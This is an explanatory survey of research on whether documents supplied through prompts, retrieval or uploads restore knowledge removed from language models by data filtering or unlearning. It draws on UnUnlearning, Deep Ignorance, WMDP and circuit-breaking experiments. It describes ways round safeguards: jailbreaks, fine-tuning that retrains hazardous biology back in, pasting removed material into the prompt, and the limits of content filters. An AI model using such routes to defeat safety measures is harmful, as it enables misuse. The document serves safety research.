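# Whether supplied documents restore knowledge removed from a language model by data filtering or unlearning

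## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a model, and how can a document supply it again?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights, which come to encode many of the facts in those documents. Some of these facts relate to weapons, so developers have tried to make models safer by keeping such knowledge out of the weights or removing it afterwards. But many products built around language models also search the web, look through a company's files or accept uploaded documents, and any of these can put a text on the missing subject into the model's input when a user asks about it.

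### The weights and the prompt

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, with nothing relevant in the prompt. The prompt is all the text the model receives when asked for an answer: the user's question, the developer's instructions, and any documents the software has added. Supplied knowledge is what reaches the model at the time of use, through the prompt, an uploaded file, a retrieval system or a tool. It does not change the weights, so the model must receive it again each time.

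*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) counts both as knowledge, along with evidence that a model could retrieve but hasn't yet. Under this broad definition, the claim that a model does not know how to do something can be true of its weights but false of the product a customer uses.

Supplied text can also conflict with what a model learned in training. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models often ignored such text. A model that lacks the relevant knowledge presumably has less that conflicts with the document.

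### One question through a retrieval system

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the usual way of fetching documents for a model "retrieval-augmented generation" in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Software searches a document store and puts the passages it finds into the model's prompt. As an invented example, suppose that Odile Brandt is a novelist from Turku whose mother kept bees for a living, and that a user asks what Odile Brandt's mother did.

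Before the question arrives, the software cuts its documents into short chunks and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. Lewis and colleagues cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words.

Then the software turns the question into a search query, perhaps "Odile Brandt mother occupation". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes more elaborate systems that split a hard question into several easier ones, add related terms, or generate a made-up answer and search for text that resembles it. Next, the software computes an embedding for the query and compares it with the stored embeddings. Lewis and colleagues scored each chunk by the inner product (the two embeddings multiplied entry by entry, then summed) and kept the five or ten highest-scoring chunks.

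The chunks now go into the prompt. In the set-up of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the software took the top five, pasted them under a one-line instruction to answer from the following context, added the user's question, and sent the whole to GPT-5. The model then generated its answer from that text. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) writes this last step as

y = G(τ, q, C)

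where y is the answer, τ the task instruction, q the user's question and C the set of chunks. Supplied knowledge enters through C. Parametric knowledge sits inside G, the model itself.

C may not contain the right passage. The search may miss the chunk about the beekeeping mother and return three reviews of her daughter's novels instead. But once a chunk is in the prompt, it makes no difference how it got there. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that retrieved documents become part of the model's current context. Text that a user pastes in becomes part of the same context.

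Text from an uploaded file can also reach the model without a search. OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* says that the software extracts a document's text, puts some of it directly into the context window (the text that the model can process at once) and stores some for search. A forum thread, *Knowledge file upload limitations*, quotes OpenAI's guidance that documents with a combined length under 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) are included in full. If a single document is longer, the first 110,000 tokens go into the context window and the rest goes only into a search index. A typical scientific paper therefore reaches the model in full, including the relevant paragraph, without the need for a well-chosen search query.

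### Keeping knowledge out and taking it out

Pretraining data filtering means leaving documents on a chosen subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology texts relevant to weapons. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Earlier safeguards that developers added after training tended to fail within several hundred steps of further training, or fewer. The team hypothesized that an attacker would find it much harder to bring out knowledge that a model had never learned.

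Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The idea is older than today's language models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces it to privacy law and the need to delete one person's records from a system that had already trained on them. The forget set is the material whose knowledge must be removed, and the retain set is the material on which the model must keep its performance. In the Brandt example, her biography would be the forget set and the biographies of other novelists the retain set.

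One way to do this is obvious and expensive: throw the model away and train a new one on the retain set alone. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, take that retrained model as the standard. Exact unlearning gives a model that behaves identically to it. Since few developers can afford to retrain for every request, most methods only approximate the result by adjusting the existing weights, for instance by training the model to give the text of the forget set a low probability. The test of success is still the comparison with retraining. For any measurement m and any body of text D,

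m(f_unlearn, D) ≈ m(f_retrain, D)

should hold, where f_unlearn is the unlearned model and f_retrain the one that never trained on the forget set.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning as a defence against misuse. Developers ordinarily train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that persuade or trick a model into complying. If the knowledge is gone, a successful jailbreak obtains nothing useful. Li and colleagues also argued that unlearning has an advantage over filtering. Customers may put hazardous knowledge back by training a model further on their own data, and a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning after that, just before it serves the model. They conceded that removing this knowledge has a drawback, because much of it, especially in computer security,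 is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish unlearning for privacy, which targets a particular set of documents, from unlearning for safety, which targets a body of information, whichever documents taught it to the model. Nobody can list every text from which a model might have learned some virology, so a forget set on a hazardous subject is always to some extent a stand-in for the information itself.

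### Four benchmarks

Most experiments on the subject use one of four public test sets.

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its four-choice questions test proxy knowledge, meaning less sensitive facts that are precursors, neighbours or components of the hazardous ones. A low score suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model has it because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing, and they scored their own models on subsets of the questions that make such shortcuts harder.

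*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. The experimenter trains a model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them anywhere else.

MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses real text. In one half, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about them. The other half uses BBC news articles.

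*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous people as the targets to be forgotten. The experimenter gets only the name of the person, with no forget set or retain set to train on. This is closer to the position of a developer who cannot trace where a model learned something.

### Closed-book and open-book tests

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used "closed-book question answering" to mean asking a model a question with no accompanying text, so that any correct answer has to come from the weights. An open-book test asks the same question but supplies a passage that contains the answer.

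Suppose a developer trains a model on Odile Brandt's biography and then uses unlearning to remove it. In a closed-book test, the model answers the question about her mother's trade incorrectly or with "I don't know." In an open-book test, the tester pastes the biography, including the sentence about the bees, above the question, and the model answers that her mother was a beekeeper.

A document can supply knowledge that was absent from a model's training data, but only if the model can make use of text. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) studied a family of small models whose entire pretraining data is public, so they could sort the questions in two standard test sets by whether the answer appeared anywhere in that data. When the answer was absent, a model with 1.9 billion parameters (individual weights) got 1.5% of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, right without the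 passage and 55% right with it. With the passage, the larger models in the family reached 61%, while the smallest, with 561 million parameters, stayed under 10%.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they answer from supplied evidence instead of recall. Without supplied documents, the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on LAMA, a set of factual questions, fell from 34.7% to 3.9%.

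An open-book test is easier than working with a real retrieval system, because the tester always includes the right passage and usually nothing else. Gu and colleagues added irrelevant passages to questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. When the answer passage was placed furthest from the question, accuracy fell from 49% with no irrelevant passages to 45% with one and 38% with four. Open-book scores are therefore closer to an upper limit on what retrieval can restore than to a prediction of what it will restore.

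### Two different things called recovery

Now suppose the tester pastes in a different text about Odile Brandt, one that covers her childhood in Turku and the plots of her novels but doesn't mention her mother's work. The model again answers that her mother was a beekeeper. Unless the model guessed, the fact was still in its weights, and the text only helped the model recall it. This is residual knowledge, which is target knowledge that remains encoded after an attempt to remove it.

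A hint in the prompt can draw out knowledge stored in a model's weights. When Lewis and colleagues gave a language model without retrieval the words "The Sun" in a partly written quiz question about Hemingway, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. Jin and colleagues found a similar but unwanted effect in models that seemed to have forgotten a famous person when asked plain questions. These models revealed facts more readily when given fill-in-the-blank sentences or adversarial prompts, such as requests to play a role. A plain closed-book test can miss such knowledge because, as Maini and colleagues note, a model may decline to answer questions about a person while still storing the information. TOFU therefore also compares the probabilities the model assigns to a correct answer and to several false ones.

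Only the Brandt case in which the page omits the bees is evidence against the removal, though people describe both cases as the knowledge "coming back". The standard for removal is a model that never trained on Brandt's biography. That model would also answer correctly with the biography in its prompt, much as the models in *NanoKnow* answered questions about facts absent from their training data. We would therefore expect a correct answer to the open-book question whether removal succeeded or failed. (Whether such removal is worth having if a pasted page undoes its effect is a separate question about the purpose of unlearning.) With the uninformative page, the never-trained model should do no better than chance, so an unlearned model that does better has retained some of the knowledge.

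Hints vary in how much they reveal. A page which mentions that the family sold honey at the market does not state the mother's trade, yet a model with no trace of Brandt in its weights could work it out. Lewis and colleagues reported that their system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, and they attributed this to both clues in the passages and the model's own memory. To separate the two, a tester can give the same hint to the retrained model and see whether it does equally well. This takes little compute with TOFU, where the tester can train a second model without the forgotten authors, but for a hazardous subject it requires pretraining a whole second model on filtered data.

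A model can still use knowledge stored in its weights when the prompt includes a passage that states the answer. With the passage in the prompt, the 1.9-billion-parameter model of Gu and colleagues scored 67% on SQuAD questions whose answers had been in its training data, against 55% on those whose answers had not. Part of that gap may arise because questions about widely documented facts are easier. But the gap suggests that an open-book score can reflect both supplied and residual knowledge, in proportions that can't be determined from the score alone.

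## Why does even perfect removal leave a model able to use supplied knowledge?

A model that never trained on Odile Brandt's biography can still answer questions about her when a user pastes the biography into the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues generalized from cases like this one and concluded that unlearning alone can't keep a capable model from using forbidden knowledge, however good the methods become.

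### The argument

The argument applies only to unlearning for safety, which Shumailov and colleagues call content regulation. Unlearning for privacy involves a promise about training. A developer who unlearns for safety claims that the model will be unable to perform some task when it is in use, and by then the developer no longer chooses all the text it receives.

From there the reasoning is short. Language models are capable of in-context learning, which means using information or examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. The developer has to leave a great deal of ordinary knowledge in the model, because permitted tasks depend on it. A user can then write a prompt that defines the missing concept in terms of that ordinary knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues named the result "ununlearning": in-context learning brings in knowledge that the developer removed or that the model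 never had. They wrote it informally as

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

where M is the original model, X̂ the forbidden material and M̂ the model after unlearning. In other words, on questions about the forbidden material, the unlearned model with a suitable prompt gives roughly the answers that the original gave without one.

Shumailov and colleagues claimed only that some suitable prompt exists. They did not specify how close the answers must be or how long the prompt may be, so a prompt that contained an entire textbook would count.

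### Cats, tigers and zebras

Their main example starts from six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. Three concepts combine these features:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose the developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and deletes the concept perfectly. The model still retains the concepts of cats and of stripes, which it needs for zebras. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat and asks whether tigers have tails, the model can combine this definition with its knowledge of cats and answer yes, even though the definition doesn't mention tails.

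The developer could also remove the model's knowledge of stripes. The user's description would then help the model little, but the model could no longer tell a zebra from any other big animal that gallops.

For real knowledge, the formula can hold only for questions that the prompt and the model's remaining knowledge can answer together. A description restores only what follows from it. The model can't work out how long a tiger's pregnancy lasts from "a big, striped cat", or what Odile Brandt's mother did for a living from a definition of "novelist". The user has to supply a text that states such facts.

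Some researchers do try to remove the facts from which a model could deduce the target fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines "deep unlearning" as removal after which the target fact no longer follows from the facts the model retains. A model that has forgotten who Xavier Ross's wife is, but remembers that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, fails this test. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backwards from the target fact to find which supporting facts to remove.

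A model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge, with no help from the user, as Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Deep unlearning addresses this weakness, but a prompt adds facts to the ones the model retained. To withstand every prompt, removal would have to ensure that k does not follow from K \ U and P together, for any set of facts P that a user might supply. P can include k itself, and then k follows no matter what the developer put in U.

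### Exact unlearning and ideal filtering

Even exact unlearning would leave a model able to use supplied knowledge. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact unlearning as producing the same probability distribution over the weights as retraining without the deleted data, since training involves chance and gives a slightly different model each time. The answers to any given prompt then have the same distribution too, including prompts that contain the deleted biography. An exactly unlearned model must therefore use the biography as well as a model never trained on it would. A method that left the model unable to understand the biography would fail as exact unlearning, because it would have destroyed an ability that the never-trained model has.

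Ideal data filtering, which misses no document on the subject, produces the never-trained model directly, and that model can read. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that filtering would stop attackers who train a model further, and they may be right about that, but a user who pastes in a document doesn't need to train anything. (Their own tests of filtered models with the missing documents supplied come in the next section.)

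Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a specified set of training data. They would describe attempts to block a subject, which safety researchers have been calling unlearning, as suppression, editing or alignment. They argue that the boundaries of a subject are a matter of policy. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France must also decide whether it should avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, and no comparison with a retrained model can settle that.

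Their definition makes the word "ununlearning" somewhat less paradoxical, since a model that answers from a supplied document hasn't failed at unlearning. But the definition doesn't help a developer who wanted a model that would not reason about tigers, because the model still does so even though it meets the strictest standard of unlearning.

### Removing data and controlling outputs

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make a broader case, aimed at lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers. They separate removal, which takes the influence of particular training data out of a model, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Neither guarantees the other. (Five of the nine authors of *UnUnlearning* also worked on this paper, so the agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks.)

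One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse pictures, yet the model can draw something that resembles him when a user types "Mickey Mouse". The prompt supplies only a name. The model learned his appearance from people's own photographs, which nobody thought to exclude but an ideal filter would have removed.

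Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's records, and a user then enters that person's address and demographic details and asks about their health. The model may still infer something private by combining those details with patterns it learned from similar people, even though the user supplied nothing about the person's health.

This case suggests that Shumailov and colleagues drew their boundary slightly wrong by setting privacy aside. Retraining resolves the complaint if the person objected only to a company training on their data without consent, but not if they wanted the model never to reveal information about their health. The boundary depends on whether a promise concerns training or outputs, and people make both kinds of promise about privacy.

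When knowledge is removed for safety, the aim is nearly always to limit what the model outputs. Bogen and colleagues point out that a user can supply the removed information in the prompt, and the model might then answer as if nothing had been unlearned. They add that evaluations often don't test for this. WMDP's multiple-choice questions, for instance, don't let a user supply material and ask the model to reason about it. Bogen and colleagues advise policymakers to stop expecting a model that can do "everything but X", because the ability to generalise that makes these models useful also lets them work around a small, targeted gap.

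### Where the argument could fail

Shumailov and colleagues reported no experiments. Their logic is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on three assumptions.

The most basic reason is that models are good at learning from a prompt. If they were not, a supplied document would do little, and removal would last. The open-book scores in *NanoKnow* showed that models can read an answer off a page, but harder uses are less certain. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these with 500 long contexts, written by experts, that contain new or obscure material, such as the complete legal system of an invented country. The experts also wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this material, such as deciding a court case under those laws. Without the context, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

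Missing information is unlikely to explain the low scores. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that 95.5% of the requirements it examined in these tasks can be traced to the task or its context. It also reports that twelve methods for helping models learn from the context gave limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt.

These results are evidence against reading the formula to mean that a document fully replaces training. They don't show how far short a document falls, because Dou and colleagues had no model that had learned the invented legal system in training, and such a model might also have decided many of the cases wrongly. The ten models also predate February 2026, and newer ones may do better. A developer could hardly rely on this weakness as a safeguard, since customers pay for models that can work with unfamiliar documents and developers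 are trying to improve that ability.

The argument also assumes that the user can obtain the missing material or describe it correctly. If the material is secret, or the user doesn't know which of a thousand papers matters, the model still lacks the knowledge. A user who can define a tiger already knows what a tiger is, but may still gain from the model's work with the definition, or from its explanation of a text they have but don't understand. Someone who only knows what to search for may gain more, particularly if the model can do the searching, which a later section discusses. But a user with no text, no search tool and no idea what is missing gets nothing from in-context learning, so for that user removal works as intended.

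Finally, enough background knowledge must survive the removal for the model to understand what the user supplies. If "striped" had been removed along with "tiger", the user could try defining stripes as bands of alternating colour, and keep defining terms until they reached ones the model knew. Each extra layer of definitions would make the prompt longer and give both the user and the model another chance to make a mistake. Removing one narrow fact will leave nearly all the background in place, but filtering out a whole branch of biology might not. Whether a model can then reason with papers from that branch is an empirical question for a later section. Removing more background also causes the zebra problem. Barez and colleagues note, for example, that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities may also fail to recognise and avoid them.

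### Checking what goes in and what comes out

Since removal doesn't control what users supply, Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers need content filtering too. Here that means continuously screening user queries and model responses for attempts to reintroduce the removed knowledge, not filtering pretraining data. Either the model itself or separate software can do the screening.

They also considered teaching the model explicitly that some knowledge is off limits. That requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user may learn from a refusal which requests are worth pursuing.

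A content filter has to recognise the subject it blocks. Bogen and colleagues observe that a company that removed every trace of Spiderman from its model might therefore still need a second system that can recognise him. The product would then still contain knowledge that had been removed from the model.

Shumailov and colleagues doubted that filtering could be complete, partly because whether a query is acceptable can depend on its context. They cited *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which argues that filters that judge text by its meaning face theoretical limits. No general procedure can correctly predict what every possible program will do, and a filter that must judge programs or detailed instructions faces the same difficulty. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses standard cryptographic assumptions to derive related limits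 for filters on prompts and outputs.

Both are worst-case results. They rule out a filter that is always right, but they don't estimate how often a good filter would miss an ordinary user's upload of a forbidden paper. Glukhov and colleagues conceded that the limit on judging programs may not always matter in practice, and that their theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. They recommended treating misuse as a problem of computer security, where engineers routinely manage risks they can't eliminate, for instance by controlling who can use a system and monitoring what they do with it.

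All of these measures require a company to control the user's access to the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the filters off, and nobody monitors the prompts. O'Brien and colleagues designed their data filtering for open-weight models. The extra safeguard that Shumailov and colleagues call for is therefore hardest to impose on the models whose developers have the most reason to remove knowledge from the weights.

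## Do models trained on filtered data answer once the missing documents are supplied?

O'Brien and colleagues trained several copies of the same network from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data without texts about weapons-relevant biology. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the hardest tests of that subject without any supplied text. With a relevant abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the model trained on ordinary data.

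### How the filter worked

The main training set held about 410 million documents. Checking each one carefully would have taken too many resources, so the filter had two stages.

The first was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms. To build it, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract specialist terms from some 15,000 of the papers that Li and colleagues had labelled as containing proxy knowledge, then check each term for relevance. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the labelled papers rather than in general biology papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two listed terms and went straight into the training data.

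Documents with two or more went to the second stage, a small classifier (ModernBERT-Large) that the team had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples. It gave each part of a document a score between 0 and 1, and a document failed if any part scored above 0.0105. The whole filtering process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The team preferred removing too much to removing too little. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the target papers, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. Even with the classifier as a second check, the filter discarded a news report on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, apparently because both mentioned COVID-19.

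Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then on 50 billion in a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. The filtered models repeated a little of their data to reach the same total of 550 billion. Everything else was identical, so the missing text probably caused any consistent difference between the models.

The strong filter removed every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, which kept about half of that phase's flagged documents.

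### What the filtered models knew without help

O'Brien and colleagues ran closed-book tests on two cleaned-up subsets of WMDP-Bio. For the multiple-choice subset, they dropped every question that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 questions. The completion subset has 1,076 questions and presents each answer to the model separately. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts it for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

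The scores below come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the unfiltered model. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and text comprehension. The lenient filter used both stages throughout, with a classifier threshold of 0.5.

| Filter | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, final phase | Multiple-choice subset | Completion subset | General tests |
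|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Lenient | 0.9% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Blind guessing would score 25%, so on the completion questions the weak and strong filters removed nearly all the knowledge the unfiltered model had shown, with little effect on the general tests. On the multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still scored 34% or 35%, so filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Either some knowledge got past the filters, or models can still answer some of these questions using test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues suspected tricks when one of their attacks worked on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the completion ones.

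The unfiltered model also had little knowledge for filtering to remove. It scored 43% on the multiple-choice subset, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more data.

Missing knowledge of the subject explains the filtered models' lower scores better than a lack of practice with exam questions does. To test the effect of practice, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened with the same blocklist. Both gained about two percentage points, and the gap between them stayed almost the same.

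The researchers also tested whether hints could draw out residual knowledge. Before each test question, they placed 16 other questions from the benchmark with their answers, none of which stated the answer to the test question. The filtering remained largely effective, especially on the completion questions, as one would expect if the models had never learned the missing knowledge.

### Training the knowledge back in

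O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models remained noticeably below the unfiltered one. According to the team, filtering was more than ten times as resistant to this training as earlier safeguards had been.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand. The team thought the papers would be harder to obtain than the computing time. Li and colleagues had reported spending more than $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and questions.

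Besides filtering out documents, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the model false biology. They had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the papers with false content, and they mixed the false versions into the final phase of training. They expected this to make the real biology harder to learn, but scores often went up. They guess that even false biology familiarised the model with the vocabulary, which helped it exploit shortcuts in the questions.

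### The open-book experiment

Fine-tuning took thousands of papers and most of a day. A user who already has the right paper can paste it into the prompt instead, so the team also tested this method.

They took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. They describe three conditions for each question:

- It had a single correct answer, which an expert would know without seeing the abstract.
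- A non-expert without the abstract would find it hard.
- A non-expert with the abstract would find it trivial.

A harmless question of this kind might be "What happens to heather honey when you stir it?" Suppose it comes from an abstract which says that the honey sets to a gel in the jar and turns runny when stirred. The question is easy for a beekeeper and hard for most other people, but anyone who has just read the abstract can answer it.

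Each model took the test twice, first closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract as the supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues published the scores only as a plot, without exact figures. According to their blog post, the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and much better with it, though not quite as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers compare the open-book version to retrieval-augmented generation in which the search always works.

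A high open-book score alone would show only that the questions could be answered from the abstracts. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models on the same test also shows that filtering a whole subject out of training did little damage to a model's ability to find answers in texts on that subject.

The blog post suggests that a small gap remained because the best performance may combine what is in the weights with what is in the prompt. That fits the results of Gu and colleagues, whose model did better with a passage when the answer had also appeared in its training data. But the gap could also arise because a model that has rarely seen a field's vocabulary understands the field's abstracts less well. The open-book scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

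The account of how the questions were written is inconsistent. The instructions to Claude, which O'Brien and colleagues reproduce, ask for a challenging PhD-level open-book exam question that requires "deep understanding" and "solid background knowledge", not one that the abstract makes trivial. Claude also had to make sure that the source paper contained the answer and that the question made sense without the paper. O'Brien and colleagues don't report having people check whether the finished questions met the three conditions.

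Most of the questions could probably be answered by looking up a statement in the abstract, although the instructions asked for harder ones. Language models often write easier questions than they are asked for, and the filtered models were small, with modest general knowledge. The safer conclusion is that filtered models can find a stated answer in a text about the missing subject.

### Why circuit breaking blocked the answers

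A safeguard called circuit breaking did stop the models from using the abstracts. This training redirects a model's internal activations on harmful text so that the model cannot process that text normally. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. Later layers work from the activations of earlier ones, so the model's answer depends on them.

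The developer needs two collections of text, a harmful one and a benign one. Training adds small sets of extra weights at several layers (O'Brien and colleagues chose six, spread through the network's 32) and adjusts them towards two goals. If h stands for the original model's activations on some text and h′ for those of the altered model, the goals are roughly

h′ ≈ h on benign text

h′ · h ≈ 0 on harmful text

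The dot is the inner product, the same similarity measure that a retrieval system uses to compare a question with stored passages. A value of zero means that the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones, so the later layers receive input they were not trained to process.

Suppose a developer wanted a model that couldn't deal with honey. If the developer filtered honey out of the training data, the model would read an abstract about honey as it reads any other unfamiliar text. With circuit breaking, the words of the abstract would trigger a disruption in the model's processing. This disruption occurs whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt, because the model has to process it either way.

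O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking alone and combined with latent adversarial training, which repeatedly disturbs the model's activations in ways that bring back the unwanted answers and trains the model to resist those disturbances too. Filtered models trained with either version resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer.

According to EleutherAI, adding circuit breaking to the strongly filtered model also lowered its closed-book multiple-choice score from 35.4% to exactly 25%. Its average on general tests fell from 55.5% to 52.6%, mostly because of one test of everyday common sense. The version with latent adversarial training avoided the loss on general tests, but its multiple-choice score was slightly higher, at 27.8%.

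Despite those low scores, the knowledge must have stayed in the weights, with circuit breaking only interfering with its use. When the team fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles, the safeguard on the unfiltered model quickly stopped working. The articles can't have taught it the missing biology, since the same training didn't change the filtered models' scores.

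Filtering remains effective after a good deal of further training, but it doesn't stop the model from using an abstract pasted into the prompt. Circuit breaking does, until somebody retrains the model. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

That last result matters less for a company that keeps its weights private and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model freely. Even then, a circuit breaker that responds to the text of an abstract about a virus will hinder a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker, because the text is the same whoever pastes it in. (Some unlearning methods unintentionally damage the use of supplied text, as the next section describes.) Filtering leaves the researcher able to work with the paper, which O'Brien and colleagues count as a possible advantage when a company can choose who receives such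 documents.

### How far the result reaches

Unlike commercial assistants, the models in these experiments had no training beyond text prediction. EleutherAI warns that, as a result, they often repeat themselves and don't follow instructions. Asking them to summarise a paper or plan an experiment wasn't realistic, so a multiple-choice test was the practical option.

The models' small size probably makes the open-book result more convincing. If a weak model can find the answer in an abstract on a subject it was never trained on, a stronger one should too, as the larger models in *NanoKnow* did.

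A more serious limit is that the questions tested only proxy knowledge in one field. Each had four answer options and came with the relevant abstract. A real user would have to find the right paper, or perhaps several, and then use what they found. The experiment did not measure whether a filtered model could combine papers or notice what they leave out, which a later section discusses.

We also don't know how closely these models resemble commercial ones. By August 2025, several large developers had said publicly that they filtered harmful content from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect.

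### Filtering single tokens

If a long article on farming contains two sentences of virology, a filter that removes whole documents has to either discard the article or let those sentences through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology.

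To identify medical tokens, the researchers first labelled examples using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's activations down into features that people can describe, such as "references to health". A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. Neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated one, so that the label could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". They then trained a small classifier on these examples and used it to label the whole training set.

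Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal replaces them with a neutral placeholder, so they never appear in the model's input.

They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. After removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data could with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

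The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States, whether the filtering had removed tokens or whole documents. The two methods differed more clearly when the models wrote responses to common health questions and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of ten or more, and document filtering reduced it less. Token filtering also resisted retraining better than RMU, a leading unlearning method. For the largest models, undoing RMU took about a thirteenth as much medical text as undoing token filtering.

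In 2019, Radford and others trained the language model GPT-2 on English documents that contained occasional French sentences, usually as quotations. They could still get basic French out of it with a suitable prompt. This finding is part of the case for working with tokens.

The model must have learned some French from those scattered sentences, since a short prompt can't contain a language. The prompt drew out residual knowledge rather than supplying it. A document filter leaves such knowledge behind whenever it keeps a document for its harmless parts. Such leftovers would be common in Rathi and Radford's data, where only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Better filtering can reduce residual knowledge, but it can't stop a model from using an answer stated in the prompt.

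Rathi and Radford also discuss a related approach, knowledge localization, which Shilov and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). It steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a particular part of its weights during training, so that the developer can later delete that part. In principle it handles labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because the model may also store what it learns from unlabelled text on the subject in that part. If the deletion worked perfectly, the model would no longer know the subject but, as with filtering, could still read about it in supplied documents.

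Rathi and Radford do not report an open-book test of their own models or mention one for knowledge localization. They cite the result of O'Brien and colleagues on supplied text, and they recommend adding other safeguards for the same reason.

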